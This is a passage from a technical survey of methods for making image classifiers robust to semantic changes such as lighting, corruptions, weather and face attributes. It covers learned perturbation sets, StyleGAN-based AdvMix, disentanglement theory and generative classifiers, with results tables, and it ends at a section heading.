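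The first large experiment used 12 of the corruptions from ImageNet-C, applied to CIFAR-10 at the highest severity. These corruptions have formulas, but the generator was trained only on pairs of clean and corrupted images. The three radii in the table contain 25%, 50% and 75% of the codes of real corruptions. "Other corruptions" are three types not used in training.

| Training | Clean images | The 12 corruptions | Other corruptions | Robust accuracy, ε = 2.7 | ε = 3.9 | ε = 10.2 |
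|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ pixel limit | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 60.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Directly on corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from the generator | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial search over codes | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

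The paper's text gives 17.8% for direct training at ε = 3.9, but its table lists that score at ε = 10.2.

Adversarial search over codes performs best at every radius, with the widest margin at the largest one, partly because the test searches the same generator that supplied the training images. The corrupted images are a fairer test of whether the generator has learned something useful, because it did not make them. On these images, using the generator raises accuracy over direct training by about 3 points for the 12 corruptions and 5 points for the others, and random samples work as well as adversarial search.

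Judging by the second and third rows, the worst images in the set seem to differ from real corruptions. On the 12 corruptions, a network trained against small pixel changes scores 71.2%, far below the directly trained network's 87.7%. Under the search at ε = 3.9, however, it scores 50.7% and the directly trained network scores 37.2%. The search probably finds fine pixel patterns that the generator can add to a picture, and training against pixel changes helps with those.

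For lighting, Wong and Kolter used a dataset of about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lightings. None of the 25 counts as the original, so the generator learned from random pairs of lightings. The classifier had to label the material at each pixel, such as fabric, plastic or paper. The scores are shares of pixels in 30 test scenes.

| Training | Real lightings | ε = 7.35 | ε = 8.81 | ε = 17 |
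|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting | 37.2% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 14.9% |
| All photographed lightings | 45.2% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 27.1% |
| Random samples from the generator | 41.5% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Adversarial search over codes | 41.7% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 35.4% |

At the largest radius, adversarial search reaches 35.4%, against 27.1% for training on all the photographed lightings. But training on the photographs scores best on real lightings, by 3.5 points. A designer who has 25 photographs of every scene and expects ordinary lighting, rather than the worst the generator can produce, would do better to train on the photographs directly.

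Randomized smoothing can also be applied to the code instead of the pixels. The classifier labels many generated versions of an image and returns the most common label, and the certificate covers all codes within a given radius. Wong and Kolter certified 39.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 3.9 and none at 10.2. For lighting, they certified 12.4% of pixels at radius 7.35, a radius that contains half of the real lightings. These proofs cover only images the generator can make, so they exclude any real lighting that it cannot reproduce exactly.

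### Coverage without validity

The necessary subset property measures coverage, so a set can satisfy it and still contain any number of images with a different correct label. The set of all possible images satisfies it perfectly, because it contains every real x̃. For a less extreme example, suppose someone adds a photograph of a bicycle to a good perturbation set for a photograph of a bird. The set still contains the nearest match to every real change of lighting, so δ stays the same, but a classifier that meets the requirement must now label the bicycle a bird.

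The sufficient likelihood property excludes a generator that spreads its samples evenly over all possible images, because it would give each real x̃ a minute probability density. But the property only constrains averages. Suppose a generator produces properly relit birds 99% of the time and bicycles 1% of the time. The density it gives to each real photograph is at most 1% lower than if it produced only relit birds. In training with random samples, 1% of the labels are wrong, which most classifiers can tolerate. Adversarial training searches for the image with the highest loss, which for a classifier that recognises bicycles is a bicycle labelled "bird", so a rare false accept can become a common training example.

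Wong and Kolter discuss a related gap in their theory. A generator can have a tiny average error and still produce something very different at a few codes. They illustrate this with a function that has a narrow spike of height a and base width 2/a². As a grows, the function's average falls towards zero while its maximum rises without limit. They point out that their training does not bound the largest deviation, and add that a low bound would be undesirable because a rotated digit is supposed to be far from the original in pixels.

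Even a generated image that closely matches a real photograph may not have the right label. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.005 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is an ℓ2 distance of about 3.9. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 distance of at most about 1.7, and Bartoldson and colleagues found images within that limit that people misread. The generator is more likely to blur the image slightly than to change the animal, but we can't tell which it did from the mean squared error alone.

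This type of generator is unlikely to swap a bird for a bicycle, because none of its training pairs contains such a swap and the divergence penalty discourages codes from carrying information about new objects. It is more likely to hide what was already there. At the full lighting radius of 17, Wong and Kolter's search produced dark shadows that began to obscure the objects. If a person can no longer tell whether a surface is fabric or plastic, the oracle's answer for those pixels is "none of these", but the score still counts the original material as correct. Some of the errors counted at that radius may therefore not be real mistakes.

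A smaller radius reduces this risk but covers fewer changes. In the corruption experiment, a radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but excludes snow, fog and frost entirely. The designer still has to choose the radius ε. To find the largest one that preserves the labels, someone would have to show people samples at each radius.

### Two unpaired collections

Robey and colleagues avoid the need for pairs. They write the generator as G(x, δ), where δ is a latent code for the conditions, such as how heavily it is snowing. For small images the code has two numbers, and for ImageNet photographs it has eight. Given a collection A of clear photographs and a collection B of snowy ones, training tries to satisfy

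P_B = G#(P_A × P_Δ).

Random clear photographs paired with random codes should produce images with the same distribution as the snowy photographs. To approximate this, Robey and colleagues use an existing image-to-image translator called MUNIT. It has an autoencoder for each collection, which compresses an image into two codes, one for the content and one for the conditions, and rebuilds the image from them. To translate a photograph, MUNIT keeps the content code and supplies a new code for the conditions. A second pair of networks is trained to distinguish translated images from real ones, which helps make the translations more realistic.

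The equation does not include labels. Suppose stop signs and give-way signs are equally common in both collections, and the translator turns every clear stop sign into a snowy give-way sign and every clear give-way sign into a snowy stop sign. The output then has exactly the right distribution, even though every sign's label has changed. The division into two codes makes this swap unlikely, since the shape of the sign normally stays in the content code. The swap is still possible, because each autoencoder could rebuild its own images perfectly even if the same content code represented different shapes in the two autoencoders.

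If the two collections contain different proportions of each class, the translator has to change the class of some images to match them perfectly. Suppose 50% of the clear photographs and 20% of the snowy ones show stop signs. To match the snowy collection, the translator has to turn at least 30% of all the clear photographs from stop signs into something else. Anyone who collects the photographs separately should therefore check that the classes are equally common in both collections, which means labelling at least a sample of them. Paired photographs don't have this problem because both show the same scene.

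### Three ways to train on translated images

Robey and colleagues use the formula for adversarial training but replace the altered image with G(x, δ). They propose three ways to choose δ, each with a setting k.

- *Model-based robust training* (MRT) draws k random sets of codes for a batch of images and trains on the set with the highest loss.
- *Model-based adversarial training* (MAT) takes k steps through the space of codes in the direction that raises the loss.
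- *Model-based data augmentation* (MDA) draws k random codes for each image and trains on all k translations.

All three also train on the unaltered images, with an adjustable weight.

For ImageNet, Robey and colleagues trained translators on 10 classes, with ordinary photographs as one collection and photographs from ImageNet-C as the other. They used the translators to train classifiers on 50 other classes, which they tested on corrupted photographs of those classes. They compared the results with AugMix, which mixes several simple hand-written alterations.

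| Corruption | Ordinary training | AugMix | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20.9% | 1.1% | 31.1% |
| Contrast | 41.1% | 0.7% | 50.0% |
| Brightness | 26.9% | 0.6% | 53.0% |
| Fog | 8.7% | 29.1% | 24.6% |
| Frost | 16.3% | 29.5% | 36.0% |

MDA beats ordinary training on all five corruptions, by between 9 and 26 points. The comparison with AugMix is less clear. Three of AugMix's scores are near 1%, and guessing among 50 classes would give 2%, so those look like failed training runs. On the other two corruptions, MDA scores 6.5 points higher than AugMix on frost and 4.5 points lower on fog. AugMix was also trained without the test corruptions, while each of MDA's translators was trained on examples of the corruption it would be tested on.

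The translators went beyond the conditions in their training photographs. CURE-TSR is a collection of street sign images that grades each kind of bad weather or camera fault from level 0 to level 5. Robey and colleagues trained translators to turn level 0 images into level 2 images, used them to train a classifier with MRT, and tested it and two other classifiers on level 5. Only the other two had labelled level 2 images to train on.

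| Condition at level 5 | Ordinary training | Adversarial training on pixels | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

At level 3 the advantage was often small, between 0.1 and 8 points over the better of the other two classifiers. Varying δ probably gives the classifier a range of severities, including some worse than those in the photographs.

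Two translators can also work in sequence. On ImageNet photographs with both altered contrast and fog, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 23.2%, although no training image had both changes. As with repeated rotations, two changes that are harmless separately may hide the object when combined. A person may also be unable to name the object in heavy fog with low contrast.

### Reusing a generator on other images

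A translator is more useful if it works on pictures unlike those it learned from. Robey and colleagues trained one to change the background of MNIST digits from blue to red, then applied it to other collections of small images. Accuracy on red backgrounds rose from 47.9% to 89.3% for Japanese characters and from 69.3% to 81.4% for clothing. A translator that learned to change brightness on German traffic signs raised accuracy on darkened CURE-TSR signs from 47.6% to 73.0%.

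Snow transferred less well. A translator trained on ImageNet raised accuracy on snowy street signs from 52.0% to 62.2%, less than half the gain from one trained on snowy street signs, which raised it to 74.5%. A uniform background or a change of brightness looks much the same in any picture, but the appearance of snow depends on the scene and, in ImageNet-C, on the program that drew it.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey's 2024 doctoral thesis, describes an experiment with misleading backgrounds. In one version of MNIST, every 0 had a red background and every other digit a blue one. An ordinary network trained on these images scored 9.8% when tested on digits that all had red backgrounds. That is about the share of 0s, presumably because the network called every digit a 0. A translator trained on the same images learned to give any digit either background, and training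 a network with it raised the score to about 97%.

Here the data could not show that colour was irrelevant. The background carried information about the label, so it was not a nuisance by Achille and Soatto's definition. The translator treated the background as a condition because its design tends to separate shape from colour. That separation is right for digits, but the same translator would have produced false accepts if the task had been to sort tokens by colour.

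### Random samples and worst cases

Searching for the worst image works best inside a pixel ball, but seems to add little when a generator supplies the images. In the thesis, Robey reports that random sampling usually gives more robust classifiers than steps through the code, and that MRT usually does better with k = 1 than with k = 10. With k = 1 there is only one draw to choose from, so the method is plain random augmentation. Robey suggests the diversity of the images may matter more than their difficulty.

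The evidence for preferring k = 1 is weak. Most differences in the thesis are below two points, and in a 2020 brightness test on photographs of house numbers, MRT improved slightly, from 81.2% at k = 1 to 83.2% at k = 20. MAT, the stepwise search, sometimes fails by a much larger margin. On another brightness test in the thesis, it scored 19.3%, compared with 33.3% for an ordinary network and 68.2% for MRT with k = 1. Robey's explanation is that the steps explore only codes near the starting point, while random draws cover the whole range. Another possibility is that MAT finds illegible images and trains the network on their old labels. But MAT did better than MRT in a 2020 brightness test on German traffic signs, scoring 64.8% against 50.4%.

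Wong and Kolter recommend adversarial training, which searches the generator for difficult examples, but their tables show little benefit from it on real images. Training on random samples from the generator scored 90.5% on real corruptions and 41.5% on real lightings, compared with 90.3% and 41.7% for adversarial training. The search helped only when the test also searched the generator. Because the search is also more likely to find false accepts, random sampling is the safer choice unless an attacker can choose the conditions.

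The quality of the generator matters more consistently. Robey and colleagues trained a translator to raise the contrast of house-number images, saved eight copies at stages from 10 to 4,000 training steps, and trained classifiers with each. The 10-step copy produced random noise, and its classifier was about as good as one trained without a translator. Accuracy rose with further training of the translator. The 4,000-step copy changed the contrast while keeping the digits legible, and it gave the most robust classifier. The thesis repeats this result.

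The experiment covers only one type of change and measures quality by training time. A translator can produce more realistic images without getting better at preserving the digit, because a sharp picture of the wrong digit also looks realistic. Testing whether it preserves the digit would require counting how often people read a different digit in the translated image than in the original. Robey and colleagues say there is no guarantee that a learned generator reflects natural conditions, and they leave open how accurate one needs to be.

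### Generators that need no matched examples

Newer generators can add snow to an image without anyone collecting snowy photographs for the task. Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, learn from large collections of captioned pictures. Some of them can edit a photograph according to a written instruction. *Learning Semantic-Robust Change Detection via Semantic-Invariant Self-Distillation* (2026) uses one such editor, InstructPix2Pix, to train a program that compares two images of the same place and marks what has really changed. For each training image, the method picks a weather instruction at random from a prepared list. A separate model changes the lighting, with light from any compass direction, 20 to 70 degrees above the horizon. The program learns first from these edited images and then from real ones.

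This replaces the work of collecting examples, but the designer again has to write part of the list by hand, choosing the instructions and the range of angles. The generator determines what "heavy snow" looks like. Validity matters in this task because if the editor adds or removes a building along with the snow, the program learns to ignore the kind of change it should report.

Another recent method does without both descriptions and named conditions. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, find the 500 training images closest to a given image and measure how they differ from one another. They then apply randomized smoothing with noise that is large in the directions in which these neighbours vary a lot, and small in the others. The certified set is a stretched ball:

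S(x) = { x + UΛ^(1/2)v : ‖v‖ ≤ r }

U contains the main directions of variation among the neighbours, and Λ contains the amount of variation along each. The method needs no generator network, and the radius r comes from the same formula as in ordinary smoothing.

On CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, Niazi and colleagues certified correct answers for 86% of 100 test images at the largest noise level. Ordinary smoothing certified 45%, and it answered "no smile" for every face. The researchers point out that the same noise level can change the pixels by different amounts in the two methods, so their higher figure partly reflects smaller changes. The certified changes are also much smaller than those in the sample images. With 100 random samples per face, r cannot exceed about 1.5 times the noise level σ, while a typical sample in 500 directions lies about 22σ from the original. Niazi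 and colleagues expect raw photographs to be harder than faces, because closeness in pixels means little when the same object can appear anywhere in the frame.

The random samples vary in hair, skin tone, eyes and mouths, and some have altered smiles, even though the classifier's task is to tell whether the person is smiling. If a sample has lost its smile, a classifier that correctly changes its answer gets a smaller certified radius, or none, and so scores worse than one that keeps the original answer. Both smiling and unsmiling faces can shape the noise because the neighbours are the closest images in pixels, whatever their labels. Using only neighbours with the same label would probably remove much of the variation in smiles, but it would require knowing in advance whether the person in the new photograph is smiling.

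## Faces: dividing a generator's controls into relevant and irrelevant

In Niazi and colleagues' samples, hair, skin and mouth all varied together, so some faces lost the smile that the classifier was supposed to detect. An earlier method, *AdvMix*, varies only some of a generator's controls and holds the rest fixed. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*. AdvMix needs neither a second collection of photographs nor the image pairs that Wong and Kolter's generators learn from.

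Suppose a generator, dec, makes each image from two groups of numbers, z∥ and z⊥. The first group fixes the label and the second controls everything else:

P(y | z∥, z⊥) = P(y | z∥)

Once z∥ is known, z⊥ gives no further information about the label y. The perturbation set of an image x = dec(z∥, z⊥) then contains every image with the same z∥:

S(x) = { dec(z∥, z̃⊥) : z̃⊥ in Z⊥ }

Z⊥ is the set of allowed settings for the second group. Training uses the usual formula for adversarial training, with the search confined to that group:

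min over θ of E [ max over z̃⊥ in Z⊥ of L(θ, dec(z∥, z̃⊥), y) ]

This definition has no limit ε on the distance from the original. It also avoids the problem of the 6 that becomes a 9 after six harmless turns, because replacing z⊥ repeatedly can only produce images that a single replacement could have produced. But the definition depends entirely on dividing the controls correctly. If a number that affects the label ends up in z⊥, the set contains false accepts, and there is no distance limit to keep the search away from them.

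### How StyleGAN supplies a split

Gowal and colleagues took their division from StyleGAN, a generator that Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a discriminator network learns to tell generated images from real ones, and a generator network learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real.

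StyleGAN first converts 512 random numbers into another list of 512, called w, and passes w to each of its 18 layers. The first two layers work on a grid of 4 × 4 positions, and the resolution doubles every two layers until it reaches 1024 × 1024. Each layer holds many channels, and each channel records how strongly one kind of pattern appears at every position. The layer adjusts a channel xᵢ as follows:

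aᵢ · (xᵢ − mean of xᵢ) / (standard deviation of xᵢ) + bᵢ

The strength aᵢ and the offset bᵢ come from w. Because the formula first removes the channel's old average and spread, each layer's settings affect only one step of the drawing before the next layer replaces them. Different layers can therefore take their w from different faces. Karras and colleagues copied some layers' settings from face B and kept the rest from face A.

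| Layers copied from B | Resolution | What the new face takes from B |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 4 to 8 | Pose, face shape, general hair style, glasses |
| Middle | 16 to 32 | Smaller facial features, hair style, open or closed eyes |
| Fine | 64 to 1024 | Mainly colours and fine texture |

Mixing codes during training encouraged this separation. A standard score measures how closely generated images resemble real ones, and lower is better. Mixing two codes raised the score from 4.42 to 8.22 in a generator trained without mixing, but only from 4.40 to 5.11 in one that had mixed codes for 90% of its training images. The separation is still approximate, since hair style appears in two rows of the table. It also divides the controls by the size of the visual detail they affect, without using any labels.

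AdvMix keeps the settings of the generator's coarser layers (z∥) fixed and searches over those of the fine layers (z⊥). In the paper, the fine layers for faces are those at resolutions from 128 to 1024, but the code also varies the layers at 64. For each training image, the search takes the fine-layer settings of five random faces, adjusts each set in a few small steps that raise the classifier's loss, and keeps the result with the highest loss.

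Using a real photograph requires first finding a code that reproduces it. Gowal and colleagues start from the average face and adjust its code over 2,000 steps, until the generated image resembles the photograph in its pixels and its activations in a trained network. Several codes can produce the same image, but not all of them mix well with other codes, so each step also swaps in random fine layers and adds a smaller penalty if the mixed image's activations differ from the photograph's. This favours codes that store the face in the layers AdvMix holds fixed.

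### Coloured digits

The first test used MNIST digits with added colour. In the training set each digit had its own average colour, while in the test set the colours were random. Gowal and colleagues trained a StyleGAN on the coloured training digits and treated its highest-resolution layers as irrelevant. They compared AdvMix with *RandMix*, which draws the irrelevant settings at random instead of searching. Both methods beat ordinary training and adversarial training on pixels, however closely colour and digit were linked.

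They then trained the generator on unbalanced collections, so it rarely produced some colours. In one version, they allowed only red, green and blue, and used a simple linear classifier.

| Images used to train the generator | RandMix | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 99.11% | 99.19% |
| Mostly 0s and 1s | 98.87% | 99.07% |
| Mostly 0s | 97.63% | 98.79% |
| Three colours, balanced | 88.55% | 85.07% |
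| Three colours, 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| Three colours, 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

When 99.9% of the digits are red, random draws almost never include a green one, but the search finds green digits because the classifier gets them wrong. With a balanced generator, the search helps little or not at all. Robey's preference for random draws may therefore hold only where difficult conditions are common among the draws.

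As with Robey's coloured backgrounds, the training images could not show that colour was irrelevant. When every 3 is green and every other digit has its own colour, the independence condition holds with shape as z∥ and colour as z⊥, but it also holds with the two swapped. A designer who swapped them would train a classifier to recognise colour instead of shape. The condition doesn't determine how to label a red 3, because the training set has none, yet AdvMix adds images like these. Gowal and colleagues could choose correctly because they already knew that a digit's colour doesn't affect which digit it is.

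### Smiles and three unnamed attributes

Gowal and colleagues used an existing StyleGAN and the CelebA face photographs, which are labeled for 40 attributes. They trained one classifier for smiling and one for each of three other attributes, which they did not name because they considered them sensitive. The "worst variant" columns below give the share of test faces for which a longer search found no misclassified version.

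| Training | Smiling, unaltered | Smiling, worst variant | Attribute 4, unaltered | Attribute 4, worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.22% | 18.60% | 78.05% | 0.23% |
| Adversarial, pixel limit 4/255 | 91.11% | 60.93% | 76.61% | 9.74% |
| RandMix | 90.36% | 23.51% | 76.41% | 0.42% |
| AdvMix | 92.29% | 74.55% | 79.47% | 47.95% |

On unaltered photographs, AdvMix cut the smile detector's error rate from 9.78% to 7.71%, a reduction of 21%. It raised accuracy on the other two attributes from 96.49% to 97.56% and from 83.52% to 85.65%. Wong and Kolter's search over codes brought almost no gain on these photographs. Gains on real photographs are better evidence than scores on the generator's own images. The tables give one score per method and no spread, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

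The ordinary detector was more likely to label altered faces "smiling" when they had brighter skin and rosy cheeks. It may have learned this because, as Gowal and colleagues suggest, such pictures look like flash photographs, in which people smile more often.

The worst-variant scores assume that changing the fine layers never changes the label, but the study doesn't report having people check this. The assumption is plausible for smiling, since the shape of the mouth should depend mostly on coarser layers. For attribute 4, the search found a misclassified version of nearly every face. The ordinary classifier may have been weak, or changing the fine layers may have changed the attribute. Without the attribute's name, a reader can't judge which is more likely. But AdvMix raised accuracy on unaltered photographs for this attribute too, which probably wouldn't have happened if it had trained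 on many wrong labels.

### Wearing lipstick

Gowal and colleagues concede that a suitable division is rarely available, because it is not always known which variations should affect the label. One of CelebA's 40 attributes is "wearing lipstick", and the paper's examples of AdvMix's changes include added make-up.

Suppose a lipstick detector is trained with the same split. For a face labelled "lipstick", a good detector's loss is highest at the fine settings that remove the lipstick, so training attaches the label "lipstick" to bare lips. To fit that label, the detector must ignore lip colour and rely on something in the held layers, perhaps a hair style that is common among people who wear lipstick. It would then make an invariance error whenever the lipstick changed and the hair did not.

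In *Ensembling with Deep Generative Views*, Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2021) found evidence that the right layers to vary depend on the task. They gave a classifier several generated variants of each test image and averaged its answers. Replacing the fine layers slightly raised average accuracy across the 40 face attributes. Varying the fine layers also worked best for telling SUVs, sedans and cabs apart. For twelve breeds of cat, varying the coarse layers worked best, probably because breeds differ in coat colour and texture.

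Moving the boundary between coarse and fine layers would not fix the lipstick detector, because lip colour and the colour of the lighting both depend on the fine layers. A designer would have to divide the controls within a layer. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) studied the 9,088 individual channel settings of StyleGAN2, StyleGAN's successor. Their lipstick control seemed to change only the lipstick, whereas one earlier method also changed the lightness of the face and another sometimes changed the person's identity.

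Searching the other settings while holding that one fixed could still change the colour of the lips, because 3,040 of the settings change colours across broad areas of the picture. Wu and colleagues also found no clean single control for 10 of the 26 attributes they examined, including "young" and "chubby". For the other 16, they had to inspect up to 30 candidate settings per attribute by eye.

### Why images alone cannot give the division

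Researchers call a code *disentangled* if each of its numbers controls one factor of the image, such as shape or colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can learn such a code from arbitrary unlabelled data without further assumptions.

A case with two factors shows why. Let s stand for shape and c for colour, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

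a = (s + c)/√2 and b = (s − c)/√2.

The numbers a and b are also independent and have the same normal distribution. A second generator could take a and b as its controls, work out s and c from them, and draw exactly the same pictures equally often. But changing b while holding a fixed would change both shape and colour. The pictures provide no evidence for one generator over the other. The theorem shows that infinitely many such mixed-up codes always exist for any number of independent factors above one, including factors with other distributions.

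Locatello and colleagues point out that the task may still be feasible in practice, since real images have structure that a well-chosen design can exploit. StyleGAN's layers are such a design. They tested six existing methods by training more than 12,000 models on seven collections of artificial or simple images. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and its main setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. They also found no reliable way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors.

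Later work showed that a little extra information can be enough. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of images in which some factors have changed and others have not, without labels for which ones changed. Suppose we know that exactly one factor differs in each pair. If only the colour changes, c changes and s stays the same, but both a and b change. This rules out the code (a, b), because it implies that two factors changed.

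Their theorem covers larger numbers of factors. It assumes unlimited pairs, a known number of changed factors, a smooth and reversible generator, and enough variety in which factors stay the same. In practice, the method estimates how many factors changed in each pair by comparing how far each part of the code moves. It reliably learned disentangled codes across more than 15,000 models and five image collections, one of them real photographs of a robot arm. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019), Shu, Chen and colleagues analyse more generally which kinds of partial information guarantee a disentangled code.

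These replies bring back the need for pairs, which AdvMix was meant to avoid. They also solve only part of the problem, because the 2020 theorem recovers the factors in an arbitrary order and without names. Even with a perfect control for lip colour, someone would have to identify it and put it in z∥ for a lipstick detector and in z⊥ for a smile detector.

### From faces to a thousand classes

Dividing the controls is harder for ImageNet, because colour and texture identify some of its classes and are irrelevant to others. Its photographs are also harder to encode. Chai and colleagues found that classifiers generally did worse on encoded images than on the originals, and substantially worse on ImageNet. For cars, they used three body types as classes instead of the collection's 196 models, because the encoded images did not preserve make and model. If a designer trained a classifier of car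 models on those images, many labels could be wrong even before the designer searched for a damaging change.

A more flexible code doesn't fully solve this. Wu and colleagues reproduced photographs most accurately when they let all of StyleGAN2's channel settings vary freely, but later edits looked least natural. The more restricted code w gave natural-looking edits but poorer reproductions.

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, avoided encoding by starting from generated pictures. Their generator, BigGAN, takes an ImageNet class as an input, so each picture has an intended label. They dropped the division into relevant and irrelevant controls and altered the generator's activations at every layer, scaling each change to the activation's normal spread. They assumed that small changes would leave the correct label unchanged. Their search started with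 a tight limit on the total size of the change and loosened it step by step until the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong answer.

They tested that assumption with one labeller, who did not know the purpose of the study. For each picture, the labeller chose one of four answers: it shows the named class, it shows something else, it is unclear, or it shows nothing meaningful. They discarded any picture that failed this check before or after the change, such as a Komodo dragon that no longer looked like one. Using one labeller kept the standard consistent, but they could not measure how often other people would agree.

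The table gives the average size of change that was needed to produce the chosen wrong answer. Sizes are comparable only within a column.

| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet, ordinary training | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training, ℓ2 | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

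Adversarial training on pixels made ResNet-50 much more resistant to changes in the generator's last layers, which affect texture and fine detail. In the first layers, which affect object shapes and the setting, changes about a third as large were enough to fool it. Dunn and colleagues suggest that these networks learn to ignore fine detail and so depend more on large-scale features, including some that are only loosely connected to the class. On MNIST, the same kind of training did not affect resistance to large-scale changes.

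Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning*, returned to real photographs. They objected that AdvMix changes only some of the code and had been tried only on digits and low-resolution faces. Their method first finds the code from which StyleGAN-XL, a version of StyleGAN trained on ImageNet, generates the image closest to the photograph. It then freezes the code and adjusts the generator's weights to match the photograph, make the classifier choose a random wrong class, and keep the discriminator from rejecting the image as fake. This takes about five minutes per image and stops when a distance that combines pixel differences and LPIPS reaches a limit.

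The changes included a different type of racing car and an airship without its lettering. Both are nuisance changes for ImageNet's classes, but the first would be a semantic change for a program that identifies car models. The accuracy of a classifier trained to resist corruptions fell from 77.1% to 57.7%. Some of that fall may come from imperfect reproduction rather than the attack. The main control, which removed the aim of fooling the classifier, covered only seven example images, and one of them still fooled it.

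Christensen and colleagues chose their distance limit because larger values risked changing the class, and they tested the result with 25 people and 40 photographs. When people first saw the original and its class, they judged that the class had changed in 5% of cases. Seeing the original may have made them more willing to accept the altered version. In a stricter test, other participants had to name each picture without first seeing the original or its class.

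| Pictures | Named correctly |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95% |
| Adjusted generator weights | 90% |
| Pixel attack on encoded photographs | 42.5% |
| Attack on the code only | 12.5% |

The last row shows that an unrestricted search of the code can fail badly on ImageNet, where people could no longer name most of the resulting pictures. The low score for pixel attacks probably reflects losses in encoding as well as added noise. The new method's result is encouraging but rests on few attacks, since only 13 of the 40 altered pictures fooled the classifier.

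## From digits to photographs: modelling each class instead of listing nuisances

AdvMix and similar methods use a generator to alter images, so someone still has to decide which of the generator's controls may vary. A *generative classifier* instead uses generators as models of what each class looks like, and assigns a new image to the class whose model fits it best. Nobody has to list the harmless changes, because a model of handwritten 3s learns from examples that a 3 can be slanted, thick or faint.

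The rule comes from Bayes' theorem:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x)

Here p(x | y) is the probability of the image x among pictures of class y, and p(y) is how common the class is. The denominator is the same for every class, so if all classes are equally common, the classifier only has to find the y with the highest p(x | y). When the model of a class produces images from a latent code z, this probability is

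p(x | y) = ∫ p(x | z, y) p(z) dz

The integral adds up all the ways the model could have produced x. A slanted 3 gets a high total from the model of 3s if common codes produce slanted 3s. Ordinary classifiers learn p(y | x) directly and can ignore anything in the image that doesn't help predict the label.

### Analysis by synthesis on MNIST

Schott, Rauber and colleagues built a classifier of this kind, the ABS model from the digit experiments, in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018).

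1. Train a separate variational autoencoder on the training images of each digit. This gives ten generators, and generator G_c turns a code z into an image of digit c.
2. For a new image, try 8,000 random codes in each generator and keep the best one.
3. Improve each of the ten codes in 50 small steps.
4. Score each digit by how closely its best drawing matches the image, and return the digit with the highest score.

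An autoencoder's encoder could find a code in one pass, but it is itself a network that a small change to the image could mislead. Schott and colleagues therefore use the encoders only in training. The score for digit c is, up to a constant,

s_c(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − K(z) ]

where σ is fixed and K(z) is a penalty for unusual codes.

The score can't change abruptly, because it depends on a distance. Leave out the penalty for simplicity, and suppose the closest 3 that the model can draw is at an ℓ2 distance r from the image, while the closest drawing of any other digit is at a distance d. Changing the image by ε can increase r to at most r + ε and reduce d to at least d − ε. The answer therefore stays "3" as long as

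ε < (d − r) / 2.

With r = 3 and d = 5, no change smaller than 1 can alter the answer. The full bound, with the penalty, averages 0.69 over the test digits, compared with 0.48 for an earlier network with a guarantee and similar accuracy. The bound holds only if the search finds the closest drawings.

Schott and colleagues also ran many attacks, including one designed for ABS that moves the image step by step towards the best drawing of a wrong digit. The table gives the median size of the smallest change that fooled each classifier.

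| Classifier | Accuracy, unaltered digits | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Pixels changed (ℓ0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Ordinary network, rounded pixels | 98.5% | 0.9 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 98.8% | 1.4 | 0.34 | 4 |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 | 0.23 | 22 |
| Binary-ABS | 99.0% | 1.3 | 0.44 | 36 |

ABS resists ℓ2 changes best, even though it never trained on attacked images. ABS and Binary-ABS both resist ℓ0 changes far better than the other networks. Changing four pixels could fool the network adversarially trained under an ℓ∞ limit. Much of Binary-ABS's advantage under ℓ∞ probably comes from rounding, which also helps the ordinary network.

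The smallest changes that fooled ABS often looked to the researchers like something between two digits, but both versions of ABS still gave the original digit for many of the images that people relabelled in the 2020 study. If no generator can draw anything like the image, ABS's formula gives all ten digits nearly equal probability, which is close to answering "none of these". The ordinary and adversarially trained networks confidently classified unrecognisable patterns as digits.

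The method did not carry over to photographs. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of images correctly.

### Thousands of bits for the background

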